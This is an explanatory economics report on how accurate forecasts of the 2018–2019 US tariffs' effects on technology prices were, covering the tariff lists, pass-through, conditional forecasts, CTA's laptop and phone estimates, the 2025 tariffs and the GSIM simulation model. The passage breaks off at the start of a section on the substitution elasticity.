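# How accurate were expert forecasts of the 2018–2019 tariffs' effects on technology prices?

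## The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 and the terms for judging a forecast

A tariff is a tax on imported goods, usually a percentage of their value. In the United States, the importer pays it to the federal government when the goods clear customs. In 2018 and 2019, the Trump administration raised tariffs on washing machines, solar panels, steel and aluminium from most of the world, and then on nearly two-thirds of US imports from China. Bown (2021), in *The US-China Trade War and Phase One Agreement*, puts the average US tariff on Chinese goods at about 3 percent before these increases and above 19 percent by January 2021.

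Many of the Chinese goods were electronics or parts for electronics. While the tariffs were still proposals, consultants, economists and international bodies published forecasts of their effects on prices. Those forecasts can now be compared with trade and price records. A fair comparison needs a list of which tariff applied to what and when, and a few defined terms, because "the price" of a taxed device can mean three different numbers.

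### The tariffs

The administration relied on three trade laws that let a president raise tariffs without a vote in Congress (Congressional Research Service, *Trump Administration Tariff Actions*, 2020). Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers industries injured by a surge of imports, and the administration used it for washing machines and solar panels. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that threaten national security, which was the administration's stated reason for taxing steel and aluminium. Section 301 of the 1974 act covers unfair foreign trade practices. The administration used it against China over technology transfer and intellectual property, and taxed Chinese goods in batches known as lists.

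The dates and rates below, and the official values of the China lists, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Escalating U.S. Tariffs* (2020). The figures in brackets are Bown's, based on 2017 trade. The figures for metals also come from Bown, and those for washing machines and solar panels come from Bown and Kolb's *Trump’s Trade War Timeline* (2018).

| Took effect | Goods | Added tariff | Yearly imports | Technology goods |
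|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 7, 2018 | Solar panels, and solar cells above a quota | 30%, falling 5 points a year | $8.5bn | Solar panels |
| Feb 7, 2018 | Large home washing machines | 20% up to a quota, 50% above it | $1.8bn | Washing machines |
| Mar 23, 2018 (Canada, Mexico and EU: June 1) | Steel and aluminium | 25% on steel, 10% on aluminium | $29bn and $17bn | None (materials) |
| July 6, 2018 | China, List 1 | 25% | $34bn | Machinery, advanced technology products |
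| Aug 23, 2018 | China, List 2 | 25% | $16bn | More of the same, alongside plastics |
| Sept 24, 2018 | China, List 3 | 10% | $200bn ($188bn) | Computer parts |
| May 10, 2019 | China, List 3 again | 25% instead of 10% | As above | As above |
| Sept 1, 2019 | China, List 4A | 15% (7.5% from Feb 14, 2020) | $126bn ($101bn) | Smartwatches, Bluetooth headphones, flat-panel TVs |
| Never (planned for Dec 15, 2019) | China, List 4B | 15% | $156bn ($151bn) | Phones, laptops, game consoles, computer monitors |

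The figures in the value column may be unreliable. Bown found that official totals were often larger than the trade they covered, and suspects that officials sometimes filled out a list to match a number the president had already announced. For List 4A, the official total of $126 billion is about a quarter larger than 2017 trade. A 15 percent tariff would therefore yield about $19 billion a year using the official total, but about $15 billion using 2017 trade, before any assumptions about prices. Import values for solar panels also differ, though by a smaller amount. Fajgelbaum, Goldberg, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Updates to Fajgelbaum et al. (2020) with 2019 tariff waves*, count $5.8 billion of imports, while Bown and Kolb count $8.5 billion.

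The early tariff lists fell mainly on goods that businesses buy. In *Section 232 and 301 Trade Actions in 2018*, a chapter for the US International Trade Commission, Weaver describes List 1 as mostly machinery and advanced technology products. By Bown and Kolb's count, parts, materials and equipment made up 95 percent of the $50 billion plan that became Lists 1 and 2. Chinese semiconductors were among the first targets. A tariff on a chip or a motor reaches shoppers only after an American firm has built the part into a product, and this extra step adds a source of error to forecasts of shop prices based on these lists.

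Consumer goods were about a quarter of List 3 and dominated List 4. VOVWORLD's *US trade agency affirms Trump's additional hike on Chinese goods* lists smartwatches, headphones and televisions on List 4A. The law firm Wiley's notice, *United States Trade Representative Clarifies 10% “List 4” Section 301 Tariffs*, lists phones, laptops, consoles and monitors on List 4B. Phones and laptops came to $79 billion by FreightWaves' figures, roughly half of that list. Buyers had more alternatives to Chinese suppliers for the goods on List 4A, since China supplied less than 75 percent of US imports of those goods, according to ArentFox Schiff's *End-of-Summer Section 301 China Tariffs Roundup*.

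All the rates in the table are statutory rates, the ones written in the official orders. The applied rate, which customs actually collected, was lower. Companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative, the agency that ran the China tariffs, for exclusions, and they received retroactive refunds when it agreed. Bown estimates that exclusions at some point covered 14 percent of List 1 imports by value, 9 percent of List 2, 3 percent of List 3 and 2 percent of List 4A. The government refunded or never collected about 9 percent of the $96 billion the China tariffs would otherwise have raised through 2020. The applied rate also depended on shipping dates. List 3 goods that had left a Chinese port by May 9, 2019 were still taxed at 10 percent if they landed by June 15, so for five weeks identical goods could be taxed at different rates.

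### One device from factory to shop

Suppose a factory in Shenzhen sells a hypothetical handheld device to an American importer for $100. That $100 is the ex-tariff price, which is what the foreign seller receives. The border price is what the importer pays, including any tariff, so without a tariff it is also $100. The importer and the shop together add $60 for freight, storage, wages and profit, making the retail price $160.

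Now the United States taxes the device at 25 percent. The border price follows from a formula that Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare*, use throughout their analysis:

border price = ex-tariff price × (1 + tariff rate)

What happens next depends on who gives way.

| Case | Ex-tariff price | Tariff | Border price | Retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
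| No tariff | $100 | $0 | $100 | $160 |
| Nobody absorbs anything | $100 | $25 | $125 | $185 |
| Factory cuts its price | $96 | $24 | $120 | $180 |
| Importer and shop accept less profit | $100 | $25 | $125 | $172 |
| Importer switches to Vietnam | $112 | $0 | $112 | $172 |

Pass-through is the share of a tariff that shows up in the price a buyer pays. If a product costs $100 before a 25 percent tariff and the factory keeps that price, the importer pays the full $25, and pass-through to the importer is 100 percent. If the factory cuts its price to $96, the tariff is $24 and the importer pays $20 more than before. Pass-through is then 83 percent, and the factory absorbs the other $4.

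Pass-through to the shopper can differ from pass-through to the importer. In the fourth row, the importer bears the whole tariff but the retail price rises only $12, so pass-through to the shopper is 48 percent and the remaining $13 comes out of American firms' profits. Someone who forecast "full pass-through" would be right about the importer and badly wrong about the shopper, so the phrase means little unless the forecaster says which buyer it refers to.

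Percentages can also mislead. If no one absorbs any of a 25 percent tariff, the retail price rises from $160 to $185, or 15.6 percent. The tariff applies only to the $100 that goes to the factory, which is 62.5 percent of the original retail price. Multiplying this fraction, the foreign cost share, by the tariff rate gives the 15.6 percent. A forecaster who applies the 25 percent to the retail price predicts $200, which is $15 too high. A researcher who divides 15.6 by 25 calculates a pass-through of 62.5 percent, even though the shop passed on the full $25.

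Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. If the border price rises 25 percent and the importer's orders from Shenzhen fall from 1,000 to 500, the elasticity of those orders is −2. The seller's elasticity determines whether the factory cuts its price. Amiti and colleagues describe the extreme case, perfectly elastic supply, in which foreign sellers will supply any quantity at the going price and none below it. A factory that can sell every device elsewhere for $100 has no reason to accept $96 from an American, so Americans bear the whole tariff. A factory that depends on American orders has more reason to accept a lower price.

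The last row of the table is trade diversion, a switch of imports from the taxed country to countries that escape the tax. Suppose a Vietnamese factory offers the same device for $112. At List 3's first rate of 10 percent, the Chinese device costs $110 at the border and the importer keeps buying it. At 25 percent it costs $125, so the importer switches to the Vietnamese device. Customs then collects no tariff, but the importer still pays $12 more than before the tariff. Diversion also makes the elasticity of imports from China differ from the elasticity of total imports. If 400 of the 500 lost Chinese orders moved to Vietnam, the importer's total purchases fell by only 10 percent.

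Diversion of this kind had already happened in metals. Bown describes how earlier American duties shut out most Chinese steel and aluminium, after which imports from third countries grew. The 2018 metals tariffs therefore fell mostly on allies.

The fourth and fifth rows both end at a retail price of $172. A forecaster who predicted that price because they expected retailers to accept less profit would look accurate even if every importer had instead moved to Vietnam. We can't tell from the retail price alone which explanation is right, and the two lead to different predictions for the next tariff.

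### Conditions and counterfactuals

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a tariff is imposed, for example that a 25 percent US tariff on a device will raise its retail price by $25. An unconditional forecast also accounts for whether the tariff will be imposed. If a forecaster gives the tariff a 60 percent chance, the expected rise is 0.6 × $25, or $15, even though the predicted rise is $25 with the tariff and zero without it. Most published tariff studies made conditional forecasts, but readers often took them as unconditional ones.

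A forecast of a tariff's effects can be scored only if the tariff takes effect. In 2018 economists at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute, estimated how many American jobs a 25 percent tariff on imported cars would destroy, assuming no exemptions. Bown and Kolb record the estimate and report that the tariff was delayed and did not take effect, so the estimate can't be counted as a hit or a miss. The same is true of any estimate of what the List 4B tariff would have done to laptop prices.

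To count as a forecast, a study must also have been published before the tariff rate it covers took effect. List 3 therefore has two deadlines, September 24, 2018, for the 10 percent rate and May 10, 2019, for the 25 percent rate. A study from January 2019 counts as a forecast for the 25 percent rate but not for the 10 percent rate.

A tariff's effect is the difference between the actual price and the counterfactual, which is what the price would have been without the tariff. This can differ from the change in price over time, because electronics often get cheaper with age. Suppose the device sold for $160 in the summer of 2018 and $170 a year later, but would have dropped to $150 without the tariff. The price rose by $10, but the tariff's effect was $20.

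A before-and-after comparison of real trade data can wrongly suggest that tariffs increase trade. Weaver reports that US imports of the Chinese goods on the taxed lists, plus Chinese steel and aluminium, rose by about 10 percent in value between 2017 and 2018, while imports of Chinese goods outside the tariffs rose by 6 percent. But List 3, by far the largest of the 2018 lists, was taxed for only the last 14 weeks of that year, and its tariff was due to rise to 25 percent on January 1, 2019. That gave importers a strong reason for front-loading, which means importing early to beat a tariff. Weaver gives no causal analysis of the figures, and they don't support a causal conclusion on their own.

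Nobody can observe what prices would have been without the tariffs, so researchers have to estimate them. Amiti and colleagues compared price changes for the goods in each 2018 round of tariffs with price changes for goods and countries that faced no new tariff. The untaxed prices stayed fairly flat, which makes them a usable baseline. But Amiti and colleagues acknowledge that if a tariff on Chinese goods lets untaxed rivals charge more, the baseline rises too and the comparison understates the effect.

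Official forecasters made the same kind of comparison, but used models instead of untaxed goods. In January 2020, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for Congress, estimated how output and consumer prices would differ from a baseline without the tariffs. Its forecast of a loss in output could therefore be correct even if output grew.

### Who made the forecasts

The forecasts for specific devices came mostly from industry. Trade Partnership Worldwide, a Washington consultancy, wrote studies of the proposed China tariffs for the Consumer Technology Association and the National Retail Federation, whose members would have to pay the tariffs. Both groups could use the studies to argue for removing products from the tariff lists. Before settling List 3, USTR took written comments for six weeks and held six days of hearings, and by its own account it then dropped all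 or part of 297 tariff lines, including smartwatches. Groups seeking such changes gain from a high price forecast, which is a good reason to check the studies' assumptions but does not show that the forecasts were too high.

Officials defending the tariffs had the opposite interest. In March 2018, before the steel tariff took effect, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross held up a can of soup on television to argue that shoppers would hardly notice it. In August 2019, Trump said that the effect on consumers so far had been "virtually none". He was then delaying List 4B to December 15 so that Christmas goods could come in before the tariff, in case it did raise prices.

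The International Monetary Fund and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which member governments fund, published scenarios for whole economies, as did central banks, which needed to know how tariffs would affect inflation. These forecasts contain a great deal about growth but very little about the prices of individual products such as routers. The Peterson Institute, which relies on grants and donations, was more closely involved in the policy debate and often published within days of a new tariff list.

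Academic economists had the least at stake in any one tariff list, and they were also the slowest to publish. Amiti (Federal Reserve Bank of New York), Redding (Princeton) and Weinstein (Columbia) published their article on the 2018 tariffs in the fall of 2019. For most of the lists, this report uses work like theirs to measure the outcome, and the forecasts it tests came from people who had to publish sooner.

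## Predicting which tariffs would be imposed

To predict the tariffs' effects on prices in 2018 and 2019, forecasters had to assume a tariff rate before officials had settled it. The best-known forecast for phones, laptops and game consoles, the goods that drew the most attention, assumed a rate of 25 percent, but the rate turned out to be zero.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) published that forecast on June 19, 2019, when the administration was proposing a tariff of up to 25 percent on about $300 billion of Chinese goods, the batch that became Lists 4A and 4B. CTA estimated that the full 25 percent tariff would make phones imported from China cost 22 percent more, and laptops, tablets and consoles 21 percent more. The average laptop would cost $120 more, the average phone $70 more, the average console about $56 more and the average tablet about $50 more. Prices of smartwatches,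 fitness trackers and wireless earbuds would rise by a little over 6 percent.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump's Tariffs and Tech* quotes a CTA study as forecasting smaller rises of 14 percent for phones and 19 percent for laptops and consoles. These percentages probably cover all units sold in the United States, wherever they come from. The dollar amounts fit them better, since $120 is 19 percent of about $630, a plausible average laptop price.

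CTA also warned that the new tariffs would cost a family of four more than $2,000 a year and the country more than 2 million jobs. Those totals match a February 2019 study by Trade Partnership Worldwide, which its president, Laura Baughman, attached to her *Written Statement* (2019) for a House subcommittee. But the study's totals also include the effects of the metals tariffs, Lists 1 to 3 and foreign retaliation. The tariff on the remaining Chinese goods, which had not yet been imposed, accounts for $1,527 of the $2,294 cost per family, or about two-thirds.

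### What happened to each product

In August 2019, USTR's *Notice of Modification of Section 301 Action* (2019) set the rate at 10 percent for Lists 4A and 4B. It delayed the tariff on List 4B, the goods for which China supplied at least 75 percent of US imports, until December to give American buyers longer to adjust. Ten days later USTR raised both rates to 15 percent. On December 13 the two governments reached the Phase One trade deal, and USTR suspended the List 4B tariff indefinitely. Laptops were on List 4B, so the planned tariff on them had already gone from "up to" 25 percent in May to 10 percent and then 15 percent in August.

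The table gives the outcome for the main products in CTA's 2018 and 2019 studies. The April 2018 study covered televisions, monitors, batteries and ink cartridges, which were in the administration's first proposal for tariffs on China.

| Product | CTA study | List | Added tariff that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | June 2019 | 4B | None |
| Laptops and tablets | June 2019 | 4B | None |
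| Game consoles | June 2019 | 4B | None |
| Smartwatches, fitness trackers, wireless earbuds | June 2019 | 4A | 15% from Sept 1, 2019; 7.5% from Feb 14, 2020 |
| Flat-panel televisions | April 2018 | 4A | Same as above |
| Lithium-ion batteries | April 2018 | 4A | Same as above |
| Computer monitors | April 2018 | 4B | None |
| Computer circuit assemblies | 2018, at 10% and 25% | 3 | 10% from Sept 24, 2018; 25% from May 10, 2019 |

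It is less clear whether ink cartridges were taxed in this round. They belong to the customs category for printer parts, which is not on List 4B, so they either fell under the September 2019 tariff or were not covered in this round. Products that shoppers call by the same name could also be on different lists and so have different tariffs. Wired headphones were on List 4B and Bluetooth headphones on List 4A. Most televisions were on List 4A, but small tube sets with built-in video recorders were on List 4B.

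None of the four product groups in the April 2018 study was subject to the tariff in 2018. Televisions, monitors and lithium-ion batteries were on the May 2019 proposal, which covered goods that Lists 1 to 3 had left out. A 15 percent tariff on televisions and batteries took effect more than a year after the study, and the rate was halved in February 2020. Prices from 2018 therefore can't be used to test the study's figures for these three products.

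CTA's June 2019 figures for phones, laptops and consoles can't be scored either, since List 4B never took effect. As a prediction of what shoppers would pay, the laptop figure was off by the full $120. CTA wrote "if the list 4 tariffs take effect", so readers who dropped the condition are partly responsible for the mistake. But in the same release its president, Gary Shapiro, spoke of the burden on families "just as they start back-to-school shopping", which made the condition easier to overlook.

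The modellers knew that the policy was unsettled. In a statement dated the same day as CTA's release, Baughman included among the open questions whether and when the president would put tariffs on the $300 billion of Chinese goods. She also recalled that "everyone expected" the List 3 tariffs to start at 25 percent in September 2018, but they started at 10 percent.

CTA had handled that earlier uncertainty better. Its 2018 study of connected devices and printed circuit assemblies estimated the annual cost to the economy at both rates. Quality Magazine's *China Tariffs Will Cost the U.S. Economy up to $2.4 Billion Annually* reports $520.8 million at 10 percent and $2.4 billion at 25 percent. Both rates took effect in turn for the goods that stayed on List 3. Smartwatches, which USTR dropped from that list, faced no tariff until September 2019 and then one of 15 percent, a rate the study had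 not covered. A straight line between the two estimates would probably overstate the cost at 15 percent, because the cost rises 4.6-fold while the tariff rises 2.5-fold.

Exclusions could also cancel a tariff after it had taken effect. USTR opened the exclusion process for List 3 in June 2019, nine months after the tariff began, and the exclusions it later granted applied retroactively to the tariff's first day. Few importers could have counted on getting one. By mid-June 2019, according to figures in Baughman's statement, officials had approved 22 percent of requests for List 1 and none for List 2.

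In September 2019, USTR proposed raising the tariff on Lists 1 to 3 from 25 to 30 percent on October 1. The administration dropped the increase after reaching an outline deal with China on October 11. A September forecast that used the proposed rate would have overstated the tariff on every product on those lists by five percentage points.

### Splitting a forecast error in two

A forecast can miss because it assumed the wrong tariff or because it misjudged how prices respond to a tariff. Let the response be the price rise per percentage point of tariff. Then:

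forecast error = (assumed rate − actual rate) × forecast response + actual rate × (forecast response − actual response)

The first term is the policy part of the error and the second is the response part. CTA forecast that a 25 percent tariff would raise smartwatch prices by 6 percent (rounded), a response of 0.24. Suppose, for illustration, that the actual 15 percent tariff raised shop prices by 3 percent, a response of 0.20. The forecast would then be 3 points too high. The policy part would be (25 − 15) × 0.24, or 2.4 points, which is four-fifths of the error. The response part, which comes from the price model, would be 15 × (0.24 − 0.20), or 0.6 points.

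For laptops, the entire forecast error falls in the policy part. CTA's forecast of a $120 increase at a 25 percent tariff implies $4.80 per percentage point. Because the actual rate was zero, the policy part is 25 × $4.80, or $120, and the response part is zero. The record would be the same whether laptop prices would have risen by $1 or by $10 per point.

An unconditional forecast for June 2019 would have multiplied three numbers:

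expected rise = probability of the tariff × likely rate × response

Only the response comes from CTA's study; the probabilities and rates below are assumptions. By June 2019 the administration had imposed tariffs on all three of its earlier China lists, but not its threatened tariffs on Mexican goods and imported cars. That record could have supported a wide range of probabilities. List 3 was a reason to expect a starting rate below 25 percent.

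| Assumed probability of a laptop tariff | Rate if imposed: 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $14 | $22 | $36 |
| 60% | $29 | $43 | $72 |
| 90% | $43 | $65 | $108 |

With a 60 percent chance of a 15 percent tariff, the expected price rise is $43, about a third of CTA's figure. That average helps someone who buys thousands of laptops over several years. A shop setting prices for one Christmas needs to know the odds and both possible outcomes, a $72 rise with the tariff and no rise without it.

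The table also treats the probability of a tariff and the price response to it as unrelated, but in 2019 they were linked. Where China supplies most of the imports, buyers have few alternatives, so the forecast price rise is large. USTR put off the tariffs on those products until December, which left time for a trade deal to cancel them. The goods with forecast rises of 21 and 22 percent avoided the tariff, while smartwatches and earbuds, at 6 percent, did not. Applying one probability to all of List 4 would therefore have overstated the average price rise, even if that probability had been right for the list as a whole.

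The forecasts may have changed the policy. CTA released its study during USTR's seven-day hearing, where more than 300 witnesses testified. Dell, HP, Intel and Microsoft filed a joint comment on laptops, and Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft filed one on consoles. USTR wrote that its August decision took the comments into account. How much the price figures influenced that decision is unknown, but a warning that helps stop a tariff will look like a failed prediction afterwards.

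### The 2024 forecast and the tariffs of 2025

Five years later there was still no tariff on laptops and phones, and CTA again commissioned Trade Partnership Worldwide to estimate how a proposed one would affect prices. CTA's *How the Proposed Trump Tariffs Increase Prices for Consumer Technology Products* (2024) assumed that Donald Trump would impose the tariffs he proposed in his campaign, 10 percent on all imports and a further 60 percent on those from China, with no exemptions for any country or product. If sellers passed on the full cost, laptops and tablets would cost 46 percent more (45.0 percent in the detailed results), game consoles 40 percent and smartphones 26 percent. The price of the average laptop would rise by $357, from $793.

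China supplied 79 percent of imported laptops and tablets in 2023. The study's laptop estimate applies a 70 percent tariff to those imports and a 10 percent tariff to the rest, for an average of about 57 percent. The estimated 45 percent price rise is therefore 0.79 percent for each percentage point of average tariff.

The tariffs imposed in 2025 differed from those CTA had assumed. In April, Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and nine days later the White House exempted smartphones, computers and monitors from them. Phones and laptops made in China were still subject to a separate 20 percent tariff, which Trump had tied to the fentanyl trade and would halve that November. Game consoles were not exempted from the reciprocal tariffs. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* records that the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods by 125 percentage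 points that spring and cut them by 115 points in mid-May. This brought the tariff on Chinese consoles to 145 percent for about five weeks and 30 percent afterwards. CTA had assumed 70 percent, which was too low for the first period and too high for the second.

With the actual tariff rate, CTA's own laptop calculation gives a price rise of roughly $100 instead of $357. A 20 percent tariff on the 79 percent of laptop imports that came from China averages 15.8 percent across all laptop imports. At a price rise of 0.79 percent per point of tariff, laptop prices go up about 12 percent. The other $260 or so comes from tariffs that were never imposed on laptops. The $100 is rough because the price response per point changes with the rate. In CTA's January 2025 update, the forecast rise in laptop prices reaches only 68 percent with tariffs of 20 percent on all imports and 100 percent on China,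 a response of about 0.69 per point. Buyers were also moving away from Chinese laptops by 2025, which would lower the average tariff further.

### The announced rate and the collected rate

A forecaster with the right list and the right order could still use a rate that importers weren't paying. In *The Incidence of Tariffs*, Gopinath and Neiman (2025) found that the rate implied by customs revenue in 2025 was only about half the statutory rate. They attribute the difference to shipping lags, exemptions and gaps in enforcement.

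The Oman Observer's *Why haven't Trump's tariffs had a bigger impact?* reports that the average statutory rate peaked at 32.8 percent in April 2025 and stood at 27.4 percent in September, when the applied rate was 14.1 percent. Someone who predicted border prices from the September statutory rate would have forecast almost twice the true rise, even with a perfect estimate of pass-through to the importer. They would also have gotten the timing wrong, because a tariff that lasts five weeks can begin and end while a container is still at sea. The applied rate climbed slowly. Gopinath and Neiman, quoted in Axios' *Why the impact of tariffs may not be what you think* (2026), write that it "did not experience a reversal".

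Some of the gap comes from how economists calculate the two averages. The statutory average in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* uses each product's share of imports in 2024, before the tariffs, while the applied average divides the duties collected by the imports that arrived. When an importer switches from China to Vietnam, the applied average falls, but the importer may still pay more for the goods, as in the example of the $112 Vietnamese device. The applied rate can therefore understate the cost to buyers even as the statutory rate overstates it.

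The 2018–2019 gap looks smaller. Bown estimates that the government refunded or never collected about 9 percent of the China tariffs, but that counts only exclusions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure. The earlier increase was also much smaller across the economy. According to Chicago Booth, it roughly doubled the average statutory rate, from 2 to 4 percent.

Courts can change the rate after importers have paid it. The Supreme Court struck down the 2025 tariffs that rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, including the reciprocal and fentanyl tariffs, and Siddiqui (2026), in *Forget the RAM crisis*, mentions that Amazon has been issuing tariff refunds to shoppers. The administration replaced those tariffs with a temporary 10 percent tariff and then, on July 24, 2026, with tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on most imports from 60 economies, which it justified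 by their failure to ban goods made with forced labour. Officials put the coverage at 99.4 percent of US imports, but according to Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026), a wide range of previously exempt goods stayed exempt. If phones and laptops kept their 2025 exemption, the new tariffs did not apply to them.

Further proposals were pending at the start of December 2026. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists draft ceilings of 20 percent for most Chinese goods and 35 percent for Vietnam, or 20 percent if Vietnam signed a trade agreement. Importers who moved to Vietnam to avoid the China tariffs could end up paying the higher rate. Ahn Young-guk's report in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (2026) lists IT devices among the exclusions, at least for South Korea. But in August Siddiqui reported that the government was also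 considering a tariff on laptops, consoles and probably phones that contain foreign chips, on top of the 25 percent semiconductor tariff already in force. A forecaster predicting the price of a laptop in 2027 would have to estimate how likely each proposal is to take effect and how likely it is to exempt laptops.

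## Computing a price forecast: the models used

In spring 2018, Trump administration officials argued that tariffs on Chinese goods would barely affect American shoppers because importers could buy from other countries. Trade Partnership Worldwide's *Estimated Impacts of Proposed Tariffs on Imports from China* (2018) tested that argument for televisions, monitors, batteries and ink cartridges. A fair test required a model in which buyers can switch to suppliers outside China, so the paper used the global simulation model (GSIM).

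GSIM is a partial-equilibrium model, which covers the market for one product and holds the rest of the economy fixed. Francois and Hall (2009), in *Global Simulation Analysis of Industry-Level Trade Policy*, present it as a way to study tariffs one industry at a time across many countries. Joseph Francois was also a founder and managing director of Trade Partnership Worldwide, according to the study that Baughman attached to her statement to Congress. The consultancy was therefore using its own director's model, though the World Bank's *Simulation Tool* includes a version that any registered user can download.

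### How GSIM finds a price

*Partial-equilibrium trade-policy simulation*, a handbook chapter from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives the GSIM equations. The calculation starts with demand, treating a Chinese television and a Mexican television as different products that can only partly replace each other. Economists call this the Armington assumption. Without it, a slightly cheaper supplier would take the whole market.

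Two elasticities describe what American buyers do. E is the elasticity of demand for televisions in general, and it is negative: if all televisions cost 1 percent more, Americans buy E percent fewer. S is the elasticity of substitution between countries' versions. If Chinese sets become 1 percent dearer relative to Mexican ones, the ratio of Chinese to Mexican sales falls by S percent. With China's share of American spending on televisions, these give the effect of a 1 percent rise in the Chinese price:

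change in Chinese sales = China's share × E − (1 − China's share) × S

change in Mexican sales = China's share × (E + S)

If China's share is 20 percent, E is −2 and S is 3, a 1 percent rise in the Chinese price cuts Chinese sales by 2.8 percent and raises Mexican sales by 0.2 percent. Mexico gains only if S is larger than the absolute value of E. Otherwise, more buyers give up on a new television than switch to a Mexican one.

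Supply needs one elasticity per country:

change in Chinese output = supply elasticity × change in the Chinese ex-tariff price

UNCTAD advises modellers who think foreign factories will sell any quantity at the going price to enter 99 for the export supply elasticity, as an approximation of infinity.

Next, the spreadsheet has to find prices at which every market clears:

Chinese output = Chinese televisions bought in all countries together

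Each supplying country has one such equation and one unknown ex-tariff price. The April 2018 study divided the world into 15 countries and regions, so it had 15 of each. When the tariff takes effect, American orders for Chinese sets drop below what the factories make at the old price. The solver lowers the Chinese ex-tariff price and raises the others until no country has televisions left over or orders it can't fill. China sells to the whole world, so a small price cut is enough to find buyers for the sets that Americans no longer want.

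The last step adds the tariff to the Chinese ex-tariff price, which turns world prices into American ones, and then averages across countries:

change in the category price = sum over countries of (share × change in that country's price)

Putting the new prices back into the demand equations gives the change in purchases.

These percentage formulas are accurate only for small changes, and 25 percent isn't small. With the numbers above, they give a 70 percent drop in Chinese sales for a 25 percent price rise. With a curved demand line along which the elasticities stay constant, the drop is 47 percent. Trade Partnership Worldwide used curved demand.

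### The April 2018 forecasts

The study applied a 25 percent tariff to Chinese goods only, using 2016 trade and production data.

| Product | Price of Chinese-made goods | Price of the whole category | Purchases | Extra cost to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | +23.0% | +4.1% | −7.8% | $711m |
| Monitors | +23.5% | +2.8% | −5.4% | $172m |
| Batteries | +23.8% | +0.8% | −1.6% | $24m |
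| Ink cartridges | +22.7% | +4.1% | −7.8% | $529m |

A 25 percent tariff raises the prices of Chinese goods by slightly less than 25 percent because Chinese sellers cut their prices a little. If no earlier tariff applied, a 23.0 percent rise in the price of televisions means that the factory cut its price by 1.6 percent (1.25 × 0.984 = 1.23). Pass-through to the buyer is between 91 and 95 percent across the four products. Trade Partnership Worldwide also forecasts a 2.1 percent fall in Chinese television output, which is small because the factories have other customers.

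The study calls these figures consumer prices, but GSIM does not model retailing, so they are border prices, and the percentage rise in retail prices would be smaller. Chinese televisions averaged $192 at the border in 2016, so a 23 percent increase would be $44.

The purchases column adds no separate evidence, because in all four rows the fall in purchases is what an E of −2 would produce from the category price. A price rise of 4.1 percent, for example, gives 1/1.041² = 0.923, a fall of nearly 8 percent. The same value for televisions and ink cartridges suggests that E was a general setting rather than measured for each category. Ignoring the minus sign, a value of 2 is also above the range of 1 to 1.5 that UNCTAD reports for most models. At 1.25, the forecast fall in television purchases would be about 5 percent.

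Buyers lose more than the country as a whole because the tariff revenue goes to the Treasury and American producers earn more. For televisions, the study puts the loss to buyers at $711 million and the net loss to the country at $322 million.

The product names are broader than the goods the consultants modelled. In May 2018 the consultants added the customs codes for those goods. The monitor codes are for video monitors, not the computer monitors on List 4B. The battery codes cover disposable lithium, silver-oxide and zinc-air cells, nickel-cadmium batteries and parts. Lithium-ion batteries, including those in laptops, are on List 4A and have a different code, so the 0.8 percent forecast does not cover them.

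### A miniature with two suppliers

The category price rises far less than the Chinese price in every row, by 4.1 percent against 23.0 for televisions. A market with two suppliers is enough to show why. Suppose Americans buy 100 televisions a year, 20 from China and 80 from Mexico, all at the same price. E is −2 and S is 3. To keep the arithmetic short, let both countries' factories hold their ex-tariff prices, so a 25 percent tariff raises the Chinese price by the full 25 percent and leaves the Mexican price alone. With curved demand the category price is:

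category price = [0.2 × 1.25^(1 − S) + 0.8]^(1 ÷ (1 − S))

When S is 3, the calculation uses 1.25⁻², which is 0.64. Then 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 = 0.928, and 1/√0.928 ≈ 1.038, a rise of 3.8 percent.

| S | Category price | Chinese sets sold (20 before) | Mexican sets sold (80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no switching) | +5.0% | 18.1 | 72.6 |
| 1.5 (halved) | +4.4% | 14.0 | 78.3 |
| 3 | +3.8% | 10.6 | 83.0 |
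| 6 (doubled) | +2.9% | 5.9 | 89.8 |

The forecast is only 3.8 percent mainly because the 25 percent rise applies to just a fifth of the market. Without any switching, the average rise would be 5 percent, and switching lowers it by 1.2 points. Halving S raises the forecast by 0.6 points, and doubling S lowers it by 0.9.

China's share matters more. If China supplied 40 of the 100 sets, the category price would rise by 8.1 percent with the same elasticities. At 75 percent, the threshold that USTR used for List 4B, it would rise by 17 percent. The officials who expected buyers to switch to other suppliers therefore had a reasonable case for goods with a small Chinese share, but a poor one for laptops. The two sets of 2019 CTA figures in the last section fit the same arithmetic. Price increases of 21 percent for Chinese laptops and 19 percent for all laptops imply a Chinese share of about 90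 percent, and increases of 22 and 14 percent for phones imply a share of about two-thirds.

Working backwards from the April 2018 table in the same way implies that China accounted for roughly a fifth of American spending on the televisions and ink cartridges in the study, about a seventh of spending on the monitors and only a few percent of spending on the batteries. The exact shares depend on S.

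The number of Chinese sets sold is far more sensitive to S than the price is, falling from 14.0 to 5.9 as S rises from the halved to the doubled value. A rough guess at S is good enough for forecasting prices but not for predicting how many orders will leave China, and it could make a forecast of trade wrong by a factor of two.

The forecast changes little if factories can respond to a lower price. The assumption here is that when the ex-tariff price falls by 1 percent, each country's factories ship 40 percent fewer sets to the United States and sell them elsewhere. With S at 3, the Chinese factory's price falls by 1.5 percent, the American price of its set rises by 23.2 percent and the category price rises by 3.7 percent. That is close to the study's result for televisions.

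A GSIM category forecast would look too high when compared with average prices from shop receipts, even if every assumption in it were correct. In the miniature example, the average price paid per set rises by only 2.8 percent because many buyers switch to the untaxed Mexican set. The formula gives 3.8 percent because it also counts, as part of the price increase, the loss to buyers who switch to a television they like less.

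### Choosing the substitution elasticity

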